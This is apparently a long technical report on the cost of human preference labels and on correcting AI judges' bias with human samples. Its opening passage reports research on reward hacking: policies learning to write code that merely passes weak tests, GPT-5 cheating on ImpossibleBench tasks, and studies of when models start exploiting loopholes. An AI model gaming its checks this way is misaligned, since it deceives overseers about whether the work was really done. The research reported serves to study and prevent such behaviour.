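In mathematics and code, a program can often check an answer without human comparisons. The check gives every answer a definite result, so two answers that look equally good are no harder to judge than any others, and a persuasive explanation cannot change the result. For these tasks, money is probably better spent on more thorough tests than on more preference labels.

The quality of the check is critical. Wen and colleagues used programming problems that had 34 tests on average. Training on all the tests improved the policy, but training on only the two simplest taught it to write programs that looked correct. Adding an unreliable check can also make a reward worse. Yao and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with a reward that compared keywords in its answers with reference answers. When they added keyword checks for evidence from the image, the exploit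 rate on ambiguous questions rose from 30.6% to 36.7%.

A capable model may also find ways around the check. On one set of *ImpossibleBench* tasks, where the tests contradict the instructions, GPT-5 cheated 54.0% of the time. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) argues that closing every loophole in advance gets harder as models become more capable and training tasks more realistic.

Deng and colleagues left loopholes in a set of coding tasks and trained models of 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on them in 325 runs. They recorded when at least half of a model's attempts involved cheating. A model that cheated more before training did not always reach this point sooner. Models reached it sooner when they made more attempts per problem or when the problems were ordered from easy to hard. Changing the order of the same problems let the researchers train for almost twice as long before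 cheating reached this level. They also built a simulator from ten runs of the smaller model, and it predicted the typical onset for the larger model with an average error of 11.3%. Runs of a small model may therefore help a team plan runs of a larger one, provided the team also measures how the larger model behaves before training.

Automatic checks usually evaluate only the final result. As Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking, a valid proof and an invented argument can receive the same score. Code that passes its tests may still be hard to maintain or fail to do what the user meant. People still have to judge these qualities, and they can do so more efficiently by reading only answers that have passed the automatic check.

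## What human labels cost

One comparison can cost 30 cents or $100, depending mainly on who makes it. Ten thousand fresh labels may therefore be a minor expense for a team training a casual chatbot but one of the largest expenses for a team training a legal assistant.

### What goes into the price

Most of the cost of a human label is usually the rater's time. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour and people in another specialty $170. Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators 10 minutes to check a program. If a comparison takes that long, a lawyer would earn about $67 for it and the other specialist about $28.

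The lab also pays the vendor's share on top of the specialist's pay. Mercor, an American company that hires professionals to train and test AI models, pays them about two-thirds of its revenue, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of financial documents seen by The Information. With that split, the lab pays $100 for the lawyer's comparison and about $43 for the other specialist's. Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company expects it to reach 56% by 2030. If that increase came entirely from higher prices, the lawyer's comparison would cost about $150. But Mercor expects it to come from growth and a different mix of business, so prices may rise much less.

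Quality checks add to labeling costs. Having three people judge every pair triples the cost of raters, while making one task in ten a hidden test with a known answer raises the cost of each real comparison by about 11%. Scale AI, another labeling company, used hidden tests when OpenAI was training GPT-2 on human preferences. OpenAI needed about 5,000 labels an hour, with a delay of less than 30 minutes, so Scale AI could not rely on its usual repeat judgments (*OpenAI achieves 1M data points/week with low-latency, high-quality human preference labeling*).

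Some of the comparisons a team buys will be unusable. If it throws away a fifth of them, each remaining one costs 25% more. The team also has to write instructions, which Lambert's textbook describes as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. Writing them costs nearly the same for a small order as for a large one. If instructions and setup cost $20,000, they add about $13 to each comparison in an order of 1,500 but only 25 cents in an order of 81,000.

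These parts combine as follows:

price per usable comparison = (hourly pay × hours per judgment × judgments per pair) / (raters' share of revenue × usable share of work) + fixed costs / usable comparisons

In this example, the $170 specialist spends 10 minutes on each comparison, and each pair gets one judgment. A tenth of the tasks are hidden tests, and the team discards a fifth of the rest, which leaves 72% of the work. With $20,000 of fixed costs spread over 11,000 usable comparisons, each one costs about $61, more than twice what the specialist earned for it.

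### Prices by type of rater

*The Economics of Alignment*, a personal blog post and a weak source, gives a range for crowdworkers from 30 cents for a simple choice to 67 cents for a complex one with quality control. The post says the upper price covers expert subjects, which is not believable at current rates, since 67 cents pays for six seconds of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour. The range is more plausible for quick choices that need no special knowledge.

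Lambert's textbook puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt. The book does not break this range down by type of rater, but the range fits trained generalists. With a hypothetical wage of $25 an hour and Mercor's split, $1 pays for about a minute and a half of work and $10 for 16 minutes.

| Who judges | Price per comparison | Basis |
|---|---|---|
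| Crowdworker | $0.30 to $0.67 | *The Economics of Alignment* |
| Trained generalist | $1 to $10 | Lambert's range |
| Specialist at $170 an hour | $43 | 10 minutes, with Mercor's split |
| Lawyer at $400 an hour | $100 | 10 minutes, with Mercor's split |

The last two prices leave out tests, discarded work and fixed costs. They also depend heavily on the 10-minute figure. A lawyer comparing two long contracts might need an hour, which would raise the price to $600.

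### A $500,000 contract

Lambert, who has bought preference data, gives a figure of about $500,000 for six weeks of it. The textbook uses this as an example of a smaller contract, in the caption to a diagram of weekly deliveries. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert shows the same diagram but calls the contract typical. Neither source gives the number of comparisons. At $10 each, $500,000 would buy 50,000 comparisons, or about 8,300 a week, and at $1 each it would buy 500,000. At the same prices, the 1.4 million comparisons that Meta collected for Llama 2 would cost between $1.4 million and $14 million.

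In the lecture, Lambert says that teams throw out much of the first batches of data because they are still settling their goals and methods. If a contract for 50,000 comparisons arrived in equal weekly deliveries and the team discarded half of the first two weeks' work, it would keep about 41,700 at $12 each. The loss would be smaller if the vendor delivered more in later weeks, as Lambert says is usual. Over many contracts, millions of dollars' worth of data may never contribute to a released model.

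A fixed contract also makes it harder to get labels at the right point in training. Vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, and buyers must book people for mathematics and coding weeks in advance. A team may have to wait for new labels after finding that its reward model is out of date, or accept a delivery before it is ready. Lambert describes first-time buyers who reach the last weeks of a contract without much improvement and must keep collecting labels on answers from models they don't trust. A team planning several rounds of labeling would do better to negotiate flexible delivery dates at the start than to save a few cents per label.

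A vendor's first price may not last either, because vendors often discount the first batches to win customers. They also tend to serve large or famous buyers first, and some have delivered what they owed only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

### Demonstrations, rubrics and environments

Labeling companies also sell demonstrations, which are answers written by people for the model to imitate. Demonstrations go out of date more slowly than comparisons because they don't have to come from the latest version of the policy, so a team can schedule the work more freely. Lambert says that models now write better demonstrations than most people can produce at scale, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. Labs have therefore shifted much of their spending on people to other kinds of data.

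Writing a rubric takes longer than making a comparison. One prompt reprinted in the textbook specifies 7 to 20 criteria for each science question. But a grader can apply a finished rubric to thousands of answers, including those of later policies, whereas a comparison covers only two answers. A $100 rubric may therefore be a better purchase than ten $10 comparisons, as long as the rubric still covers the faults that matter.

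An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of an office program, with tasks for the model and a way to check whether it completed them. Labs also buy recordings of people at work, which can help in designing the tasks. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the Chinese data industry, gives prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of user behavior and about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a recording of a complete work process. Ten thousand behavior records would cost $1.5 million to $4.4 million.

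These products need quality checks too. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks with automatic tests, and a review of 138 of its tasks found serious problems in 59.4%. According to 硅星人Pro, Chinese labs have begun measuring what each dataset adds to a model and have blacklisted suppliers whose data was poor. Some suppliers reportedly pay experts to endorse synthetic data, so a lab buying human judgment should check that people did the work.

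### What labs spend on human data

Mercor's accounts give the clearest recent view of this market. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that, or about $560 million, came from makers of foundation models (the large general models that other products build on), including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

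Annualized figures are much larger and easy to misread. An annualized figure is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it exceeds what customers have spent in any year. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that Mercor's annualized revenue was $760 million at the end of 2025, but its actual revenue for that year was about $360 million, judging by The Information's figures. *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) reported that Mercor said it had reached $2 billion in annual recurring revenue. Sacra puts the annualized figure at $3 billion by the end of October, or $250 million a month.

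Little of this can be confidently assigned to comparisons. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) describes Mercor's business as training and evaluating models on real work, for ordinary companies as well as AI labs. Deeptune, the startup Mercor bought in July, designs training environments. Comparisons also bring in revenue outside training. Lambert notes that Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, reached about $100 million in annualized revenue within about eight months of starting to sell model comparisons to businesses.

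Spending by Chinese labs is just as hard to break down. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms. That includes some training environments, which have no separate estimate. If all the money went to comparisons at $10 each, it would buy 50 million a year, or 35 times as many as Meta collected for Llama 2.

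### Whether labels cost more than compute

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimated that data labeling cost about 3.1 times as much as training compute in 2024. For labeling, they added up revenue estimates for major vendors, such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and LabelBox. For compute, they added up the reported costs of training leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B.

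The two totals cover different activities. Vendor revenue includes every product sold to any customer, including customers who weren't training one of those models. The compute total covers only the final training runs, not earlier experiments or data center construction. Comparisons alone would have cost more than those final runs only if they made up about a third or more of vendor revenue.

Labs spend far more on compute overall than on their final training runs. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* discusses OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had costs of $34 billion, and nearly half of that went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. Some of the money was for serving users rather than training. Even so, Mercor's revenue from all its customers that year was about 1% of OpenAI's costs. Human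 data may cost more than one final training run, but these figures don't support the idea that it costs labs more than compute overall.

Zhu and Kang also found that labeling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute the rise mostly to Mercor and don't expect such growth to continue. The figure is still hard to accept as growth in total spending. Scale AI alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024. If all vendors together took in $1 billion that year, an 88-fold rise would put their 2023 total at about $11 million, which seems too low given that Scale AI had been supplying labels to OpenAI since the time of GPT-2.

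A total also can't grow faster than its fastest-growing part. Sacra's estimates for Mercor rise 35-fold, from $1 million at the end of 2023 to $34.6 million a year later. Zhu and Kang mention a reported rise from $1 million to $100 million, which would put Mercor's own growth above 88-fold but would hardly change the combined total. The 88-fold figure probably gives far too much weight to one company that started from almost nothing.

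The two case studies show how much the cost of human labels depends on the kind of data. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, used about $500,000 of training compute and about 140,000 samples for reinforcement learning. At an assumed $100 per sample, human labels would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the compute. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used $360 of compute and 600 samples, which would have cost $60,000 to label at the same price. The $100 price is reasonable for difficult problems with checked answers. If the samples had been comparisons at $1 each, MiniMax-M1's labels would have cost $140,000, less than a third of what its compute cost. SkyRL-SQL's labels would have cost $600, still more than its compute.

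### The price of an AI label

Lambert's textbook puts the price of an AI label at less than one cent, using GPT-4o as the example. A human label at $1 to $10 costs at least 100 to 1,000 times as much. *The Economics of Alignment* claims only an 11-fold saving, partly because its human labels are so cheap. GPT-4o is old by the standards of late 2026, and a newer judge that reasons at length about long answers could cost more than a cent per label.

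The gap is likely to widen. Lambert expects the cost of human labor to stay roughly constant while AI gets cheaper for the same performance. If, for example, the price of a given quality of judgment fell 13-fold a year, 81,000 AI labels that cost $810 today would cost about $62 in a year and $5 in two.

That calculation assumes a fixed level of performance. A team that always uses the newest judge may keep paying about the same per label and get better judgments rather than lower prices. AI labels are already so cheap that further price cuts hardly affect a labeling budget. Their error rate matters much more, because one human check can cost as much as 1,000 AI labels.

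### Budgets for 1,500 to 81,000 comparisons

The table below shows the cost of the minimum number of labels required by Aouad and colleagues' limit at 8, 10 and 12 nats. It assumes that each label costs 67 cents from crowdworkers, $10 from trained generalists and $100 from lawyers and similar experts. The four-round figures assume buying a full set of labels in each round. The last three rows apply the tenfold saving that Asghari and colleagues measured for their online method.

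| Collection | Comparisons | Crowd, $0.67 | Trained, $10 | Expert, $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, 8 nats | 1,500 | $1,000 | $15,000 | $150,000 |
| Offline, 10 nats | 11,000 | $7,400 | $110,000 | $1.1 million |
| Offline, 12 nats | 81,000 | $54,000 | $810,000 | $8.1 million |
| Four rounds, 8 nats | 6,000 | $4,000 | $60,000 | $600,000 |
| Four rounds, 10 nats | 44,000 | $29,000 | $440,000 | $4.4 million |
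| Four rounds, 12 nats | 324,000 | $217,000 | $3.2 million | $32.4 million |
| Online, 8 nats | 150 | $100 | $1,500 | $15,000 |
| Online, 10 nats | 1,100 | $740 | $11,000 | $110,000 |
| Online, 12 nats | 8,100 | $5,400 | $81,000 | $810,000 |

Some of these budgets are too small to work. Gao and colleagues' reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so 150 is unlikely to produce a useful one. Asghari and colleagues measured their saving against 200,000 offline labels, and it may be much smaller with a small offline set. The rows for 8 nats mainly show that labels for a small experiment are cheap unless experts have to provide them.

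The choice of rater changes the budget more than the choice of schedule does. Moving from crowdworkers to experts multiplies the cost by about 150, while going from 8 to 12 nats multiplies it by 54 and buying four full sets multiplies it by four. A team should therefore find out early which prompts need an expert. Having experts judge all 11,000 comparisons costs $1.1 million, but if they judge a tenth and crowdworkers judge the rest, the total is about $117,000.

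The price per label also determines whether online collection is worthwhile. Cutting 81,000 comparisons by 90% saves $7.3 million at expert prices but only $49,000 at crowd prices. That $49,000 might not cover the cost of engineering a continuous system that connects raters, reward model and policy.

### Costs outside the table

The prices for crowdworkers and trained generalists may already include some quality checks, but the expert price includes none. With the earlier assumptions about hidden tests and discarded work, an expert comparison would cost about $139 instead of $100. The table also leaves out the costs of instructions, the team's own time and the labels needed to measure progress. Detecting a true win rate of 52% takes about 4,900 comparisons, which would cost $49,000 at $10 each, almost half the price of the 11,000 training labels.

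Delay is harder to express in dollars. If each of four rounds needed its own six-week contract, collection alone would take 24 weeks. Speed also depends on the kind of rater. At 5,000 labels an hour, the rate OpenAI once needed from Scale AI, 81,000 comparisons would take about 16 hours. Lawyers spending 10 minutes on each comparison would need 13,500 hours, or nearly seven weeks if 100 of them worked 20 hours a week. A supplier can also become unavailable. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July, according to 茄子.

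Every round also requires compute to retrain the reward model and the policy. The extra compute can be small if training continues from the latest policy. Ackermann and colleagues' two retrainings made a run only 19% longer. Restarting from the original policy, which was safer in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, requires a full training run each time. If each run cost $500,000, as MiniMax-M1's did, four rounds would cost $1.5 million more in compute than one. The three extra sets of 11,000 labels would add $330,000 at $10 per label, but only about $22,000 at crowd prices.

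## How many human labels AI labels can save

An AI label costs less than a cent, so a team can afford one for every pair of answers. How many human labels this saves depends on the AI judge's errors. Buying more AI labels averages out random errors but not biases, as with human labels.

Suppose people prefer a new policy's answers to the old policy's on 55% of prompts. An AI judge agrees with people on 85% of the new policy's wins and 75% of its losses. The judge will pick the new policy on 0.85 × 55% + 0.25 × 45%, or 58%, of prompts. Even a million AI labels would give an estimate very close to 58% instead of the true 55%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) models judges this way, with separate error rates for good and bad outputs, and lets the rates differ between kinds of output.

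### Early results with AI labels

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) was the first major attempt to train on AI preferences. Its reward model learned from a mixture of human and AI labels, and the final policy beat supervised fine-tuning, but Anthropic did not compare the two kinds of label directly. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made that comparison at Google. They took pairs of answers that people had already labeled, had a large PaLM 2 model label the same pairs, and trained one small policy on each set of labels. People then judged the results:

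| Measure | Starting policy | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting policy's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting policy's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, people chose the summaries of the policy trained on AI labels 50% of the time and its helpful replies 52% of the time. An AI labeler the same size as the policy also worked, with a 68% win rate on summaries. Training on both AI and human labels was no better than training on human labels alone.

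These results suggested that AI labels might fully replace human labels, but they came from one round of training on three common tasks, and later comparisons have been more mixed.

### Results by task

AI labels do well when the task is to apply a definition. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained four classifiers to detect hate speech on TikTok. Classifiers trained on 3,800 labels from a GPT model matched or slightly beat those trained on 3,800 human labels. When trained on 24,774 AI labels, which cost a tenth as much as the human labels, three of the four did better than with human labels.

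Human preference labels are harder to replace. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) trained policies with DPO on labels from either GPT-4o or people. On Reddit summaries, the policy trained on AI labels beat the starting policy 59.2% of the time, and the policy trained on human labels beat it 60.2% of the time. On assistant conversations from Anthropic's public dataset, human labels gave a win rate of 55.7%, but AI labels gave 49.2%, which is no improvement over the starting policy. Lee and colleagues had found almost no difference between AI and human labels on the helpful half of the same dataset, so the judge and training method probably matter as well as the task.

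In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) tested models as judges on three preference datasets. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, matched 89.9% of the labels in Nectar, 71.2% in UltraFeedback and 47.2% in Anthropic's conversations. GPT-4 supplied Nectar's rankings, so the 89.9% shows only that one AI judge agrees with another.

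The same study suggests that AI judges may be worst for people whose tastes differ from those in the usual training data. In PRISM, which records each annotator's background, the internal activations of pretrained models separated preferred from rejected answers, but this separation shrank or disappeared after ordinary preference training.

Agreement between experts and AI can also vary within one task. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) cites a study of empathic communication in which it ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 qualities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An average over all 21 would hide which qualities still need human labels.

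### Correcting AI labels with a random human sample

A team can remove an AI judge's bias without knowing its cause. The judge labels every pair, people label a random subset, and the team uses the difference between the two sets of labels on that subset to correct the judge's total. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

In the earlier example, suppose the judge labels 100,000 pairs and picks the new policy on 58%. People label a random 1,000 of them. On those 1,000, the judge picks the new policy 59% of the time and people pick it 56%. The judge's rate is 3 points too high, so the corrected win rate is 55%.

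Subtracting the whole difference is not always best, because a poor judge adds noise of its own. A more general version gives the AI labels a weight λ:

estimate = H + λ (A_all − A_sub)

H is the human win rate on the subset, and A_all and A_sub are the judge's win rates on all pairs and on the subset. λ = 1 gives the simple correction, and λ = 0 ignores the judge. If the subset is random, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, because A_all and A_sub are equal on average.

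With unlimited AI labels, A_all is known exactly. The remaining variance, for n human labels, is:

( Var(human) − 2λ Cov(human, AI) + λ² Var(AI) ) / n

This is smallest when λ = Cov(human, AI) / Var(AI), where it equals:

(1 − ρ²) Var(human) / n

ρ is the correlation between the human and AI labels on the same pairs. Human labels alone would leave a variance of Var(human)/n, so the team can reach the same precision with 1 − ρ² times as many human labels. The last column applies this to the 9,600 comparisons needed to measure a win rate to within 1 point:

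| Correlation ρ | Share of human labels still needed | Labels needed instead of 9,600 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 8,700 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 7,200 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 4,900 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 1,800 |

Agreement rates make judges look better than they are. If both people and the judge pick each policy about half the time, the correlation ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. A judge that agrees with people on 75% of pairs has a correlation of only 0.5 and saves a quarter of the human labels, or none if λ = 1.

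Disagreement between people also limits how many human labels AI labels can save. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on 73% of pairs of summaries. At that rate, if the policies are evenly matched, 54% of the human labels would still be necessary even with a judge that knew the exact probability of each human choice, because it could not predict which person would answer. At 63% agreement, the figure Galatolo and Beloucif report for Anthropic's conversations, the minimum is 74%.

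Correcting known biases directly, for example by penalizing long answers, can make results worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for length on Nectar. With the correction, the method found 52% of the two best answers, down from 58%, because the reference rankings also favored detail. The correction helped only when the trusted standard did not share the judge's preference, and a team needs some trusted labels to find out whether the two share it.

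### The factor-of-two limit

A correlation (ρ) of 0.9 would cut human labeling by four-fifths, but a judge rarely reaches that when the model it evaluates is equally good. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. In that case, no unbiased correction can save more than half the human labels, however many AI labels the team adds.

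For example, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge's verdicts on those answers are also right 90% of the time. The judge rejects every wrong answer, but it also rejects correct answers that make up 10% of all answers. Its errors are then as common as the model's, and half its rejections are false alarms. Here ρ² is 0.44, so the team still needs 56% of the human labels.

The limit is a special case of the 1 − ρ² formula, which holds for any judge. Dorner and colleagues also proved a version of the limit for better judges. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the human sample can shrink by a factor of at most 2/ε. Shrinking the sample to the 19% in the table therefore requires a judge that makes at most about 38% as many mistakes as the model.

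The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Each answer gets a score of 0 or 1, though Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for judges that give probabilities.
- People label a uniformly random sample.
- The correction uses only the scores, not the content of the prompts.
- The judge's rate of agreement with the true scores is at least 50% but no higher than the model's own average score.

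The last assumption often fails for preference comparisons, where the model's score is its win rate. If a new policy wins 55% of the time and the judge agrees with people on 75% of pairs, the judge's agreement rate is higher than the policy's win rate, so the factor-of-two limit does not apply. The judge still saves only about 25% of the labels, because ρ is about 0.5. For two evenly matched policies, the judge must agree with people on more than 85% of pairs to save more than half the labels.

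That is close to what Dorner and colleagues found. On MT-Bench, a chatbot test, GPT-4 agreed with experts on about 85% of comparisons, and the possible saving in human labels came close to half for some models but never reached it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the saving was often much smaller. It exceeded half there only when leading models judged a far weaker one or, slightly, when a large Llama model judged a somewhat weaker one using probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. These models are old, but the theorem's limit depends on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates, so it still applies when both improve.

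An AI judge can do better when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a team has enough data to train a specialized judge. Neither condition is likely to hold for subtle preferences between two good answers.

Halving the number of human labels is still valuable when labels are expensive. At $100 per label, it would save about $245,000 on the 4,900 comparisons needed to detect a 52% win rate. The same mathematics applies when crowdworkers stand in for experts. Their labels also need correcting, and if the crowdworkers are less accurate than the model, they can save at most half the expert labels.

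### Choosing the number of human reviews

The 1 − ρ² formula assumes unlimited AI labels. Kim gives a way to plan the numbers of human and AI labels before the study starts. Let n* be the number of human reviews the study would need without AI, and N the number of items the AI judge rates. The number of human reviews n is then:

n = N / ( 1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − ρ²) )

Suppose a study would need 200 human reviews without a judge, and ρ² for the available judge is 0.7 (a correlation of 0.84). If the judge rates 2,000 items, people need to review 65 of them. If it rates only 400, they need to review about 92. Having the judge rate more than 2,000 items would save at most five more reviews, because the number of reviews can't fall below 200 × 0.3, or 60.

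The plan needs an estimate of ρ² from a pilot study. If the pilot overestimates ρ², the team will collect too few human reviews, and its final estimate will be less precise than planned. The final estimate will still be unbiased, because the team chose items for human review at random, with known probabilities.

Kim also considers having people review more of the items on which the judge is weak. Suppose a judge rates 500 items of one kind with a ρ² of 0.8 and 500 of another with a ρ² of 0.3. People would ideally review 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second, 94 in all. Reviewing both kinds at the same rate would take about 101 reviews to reach the same precision, and a poor split would take 195 (150 of the first kind and 45 of the second). Across the cases Kim calculated, the best split saved at most 12.9% compared with sampling evenly, so a team that doesn't know where its judge is weak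 loses little by sampling evenly.

### Relying on judges when human labels are scarce

Larger savings are possible if a team accepts some bias. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) ranks chatbots by combining many AI judges with a small number of human comparisons. It first estimates and removes each judge's bias toward whichever answer comes first. It then finds the pattern of scores that the judges share and adjusts it using the human comparisons. It chooses how much weight to give the judges by estimating how well each weight would predict a human comparison left out of the fit.

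AI judges could greatly reduce the number of human labels needed. Ranking 20 chatbots from human labels alone means estimating 19 score differences. If the judges' shared scores are right except for their scale, people's labels are needed only to estimate that scale, which is a single number. Cai and colleagues prove that the expected error with n human comparisons is then, to a first approximation, 1/(2n) instead of 19/(2n), so a nineteenth as many comparisons would give the same expected error.

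If the judges' shared scores are wrong by a fixed amount Δ, measured in the same units of error, then with n human comparisons, relying fully on those scores gives a better ranking than human labels alone only while nΔ is below 9. With Δ = 0.01, that limit is about 900 comparisons. The weight on the shared scores therefore has to adapt.

The measured gains are smaller than the ideal. On Chatbot Arena data with 21 AI judges, DIAL produced good rankings even when there were so few human labels that those labels alone sometimes gave no finite scores. Human labels alone gave finite scores in every trial only with 800 or more comparisons. In that range, another method that combines AI judges with human labels improved agreement with a held-out human ranking by 0.017 to 0.056, on a scale from −1 to 1, and DIAL's results were within 0.013 of that method's. When Cai and colleagues used only 2,000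 AI judgments, the version that relied fully on the judges barely improved with more human labels, while the adaptive version kept improving.

DIAL can save more than half the human labels without contradicting Dorner and colleagues' limit, which applies only to unbiased methods. But DIAL ranks whole chatbots, while a reward model has to score individual answers, and the judges' shared opinion may be less reliable for those.

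### Training on corrected labels

The same correction can enter the training loss. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, calculate the DPO loss on all the AI labels. On the pairs that people also labeled, they calculate it once with the AI labels and once with the human labels, and subtract the average difference:

corrected loss = loss(AI labels, all pairs) − [ loss(AI labels, subset) − loss(human labels, subset) ]

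In their error bound, the term that depends on the number of human labels, n, grows with √(ν/n), where ν is the rate at which people and the AI judge disagree. If they disagreed on 10% of pairs instead of 40%, a quarter as many human labels would keep this term the same.

Most of the experiments simulated the AI labels by flipping 40% of the original labels at random, then restored the true labels on 20% of the pairs. These are win rates against reference answers, at the lower of two sampling temperatures:

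| Training labels | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 47.8% | 44.0% |
| Mixed labels, ordinary DPO | 65.0% | 55.3% |
| Mixed labels, corrected DPO | 78.8% | 67.1% |
| All true labels | 80.4% | 68.0% |

The correction undid about 90% of the harm from the bad labels, but this does not mean that AI labels replaced 80% of the human ones. Labels with 40% random errors have a correlation of only about 0.2 with the true labels, so by the 1 − ρ² formula they would save 4% of a human sample. The 20% of true labels may have been nearly enough by themselves, but the experiment included no policy trained only on those.

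A more realistic test used a 1.7-billion-parameter model as the AI judge and a 30-billion-parameter model in place of people. The two agreed on 62% of pairs, and the correction recovered between 53% and 60% of the loss. Real judges make systematic errors of this kind, so the lower figure is probably a better guide. The results support correcting mixed labels instead of just pooling them. The lack of correction may also explain why Lee and colleagues gained nothing from combining human and AI labels.

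Galatolo and Beloucif build a labeler for a particular group of people by training a simple classifier on a language model's internal activations, using up to 500 human comparisons. The classifier then labels 50,000 more pairs. On Anthropic's conversations, where every ordinary judge they tried was near chance, the classifier was right 57% to 62% of the time. According to an AI judge, policies trained on the classifier's labels consistently beat policies trained directly on the same human comparisons.

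### Sending hard cases to people

Training does not require a random human sample, so a team can send people the pairs that the AI judge is most likely to get wrong. Xu and colleagues' RLTHF method does this in several rounds:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and the team trains a reward model on the labels.
2. The team ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model supports GPT-4o's label.
3. It keeps the labels with strong support and reverses those that the reward model strongly contradicts.
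4. People label pairs from the doubtful region next to the reversed ones.
5. The team trains a new reward model on the human labels, repeated several times for emphasis, and the trusted AI labels.

Human labels on 6% of the assistant conversations raised the reward model's test accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%, and labels on 7% of the summaries raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The same number of human labels on random pairs helped much less. After DPO training, the win rate on conversations was 58.1% with targeted labels, 52.5% with random ones, and 55.7% with human labels on every pair. Without any human labels, accuracy was still about 75% after repeated rounds.

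The saving of more than 90% is probably optimistic. If two annotators agree on only 63% of Anthropic's conversations, even always picking the majority's choice would match a single person's label at most about 76% of the time. The accuracy in this experiment was 89.6%, so its labels were probably much more consistent than ordinary human ones.

In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 comparisons with both human and AI labels to learn which pairs to send to people. They trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform when trained on each mixture of labels, then chose the mixture with the highest predicted performance. The resulting reward models scored 7% to 13% better on a standard benchmark than those trained on only one kind of label. The gain was 2% to 3% when the reward models were used to select answers by best-of-n. Human labels helped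 most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderate complexity.

People can also contribute more than labels. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), experts gave feedback on cases where several models disagreed, and the models used it to revise the instructions for a labeling task. The revised instructions worked better than ones the experts had written themselves. Giving this feedback was also a better use of the experts' time than editing the instructions directly.

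If people label only the hard cases, their labels will give a skewed measure of the judge's bias. The judge's error on those cases will be larger than its average error, so subtracting it from the overall win rate will overcorrect. A team should therefore have people label a random sample to measure win rates and the judge's bias, and use the rest of its human labels on hard cases. It can use the hard-case labels for measurement only if every pair had a known chance of reaching a person.

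### Repeating the correction for each policy

All these corrections apply to a fixed set of answers. When the policy changes, the judge's bias can change even if its error rates do not. In the example at the start of this section, the judge's estimate of the win rate was 58% when the true rate was 55%. If the policy improves until people prefer it 70% of the time, the same judge's estimate will be 67%. The estimate will have gone from 3 points too high to 3 points too low, and a team that kept subtracting 3 points would report 64% instead of 70%.

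The judge's error rates may also change, because the new policy's answers may contain mistakes that the judge handles worse. If they do, the correlation ρ changes, and so does the number of human labels the team needs. Dorner and colleagues stress that the correction must be re-estimated for each model.

The saving therefore applies within each round and does not build up across rounds. If testing each of four new policies takes 4,900 human comparisons, a correlation of 0.7 would reduce that to about 2,500 per policy, or about 10,000 in total. Using only the first 2,500 for all four policies would require fewer comparisons, but the results for the last three would not be guaranteed.

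Old human labels can still help while the policy stays close to the one that generated the answers. Xia and colleagues reweight the human-labeled pairs to suit the new policy, much as Ackermann and colleagues did when retraining reward models. The proofs for the corrected loss assume that the weights stay within fixed bounds, which will not hold once the policy has moved far. In one of their methods, the policy generates new answers throughout training. Those answers had no human labels, so the researchers had to use another AI model to label them.

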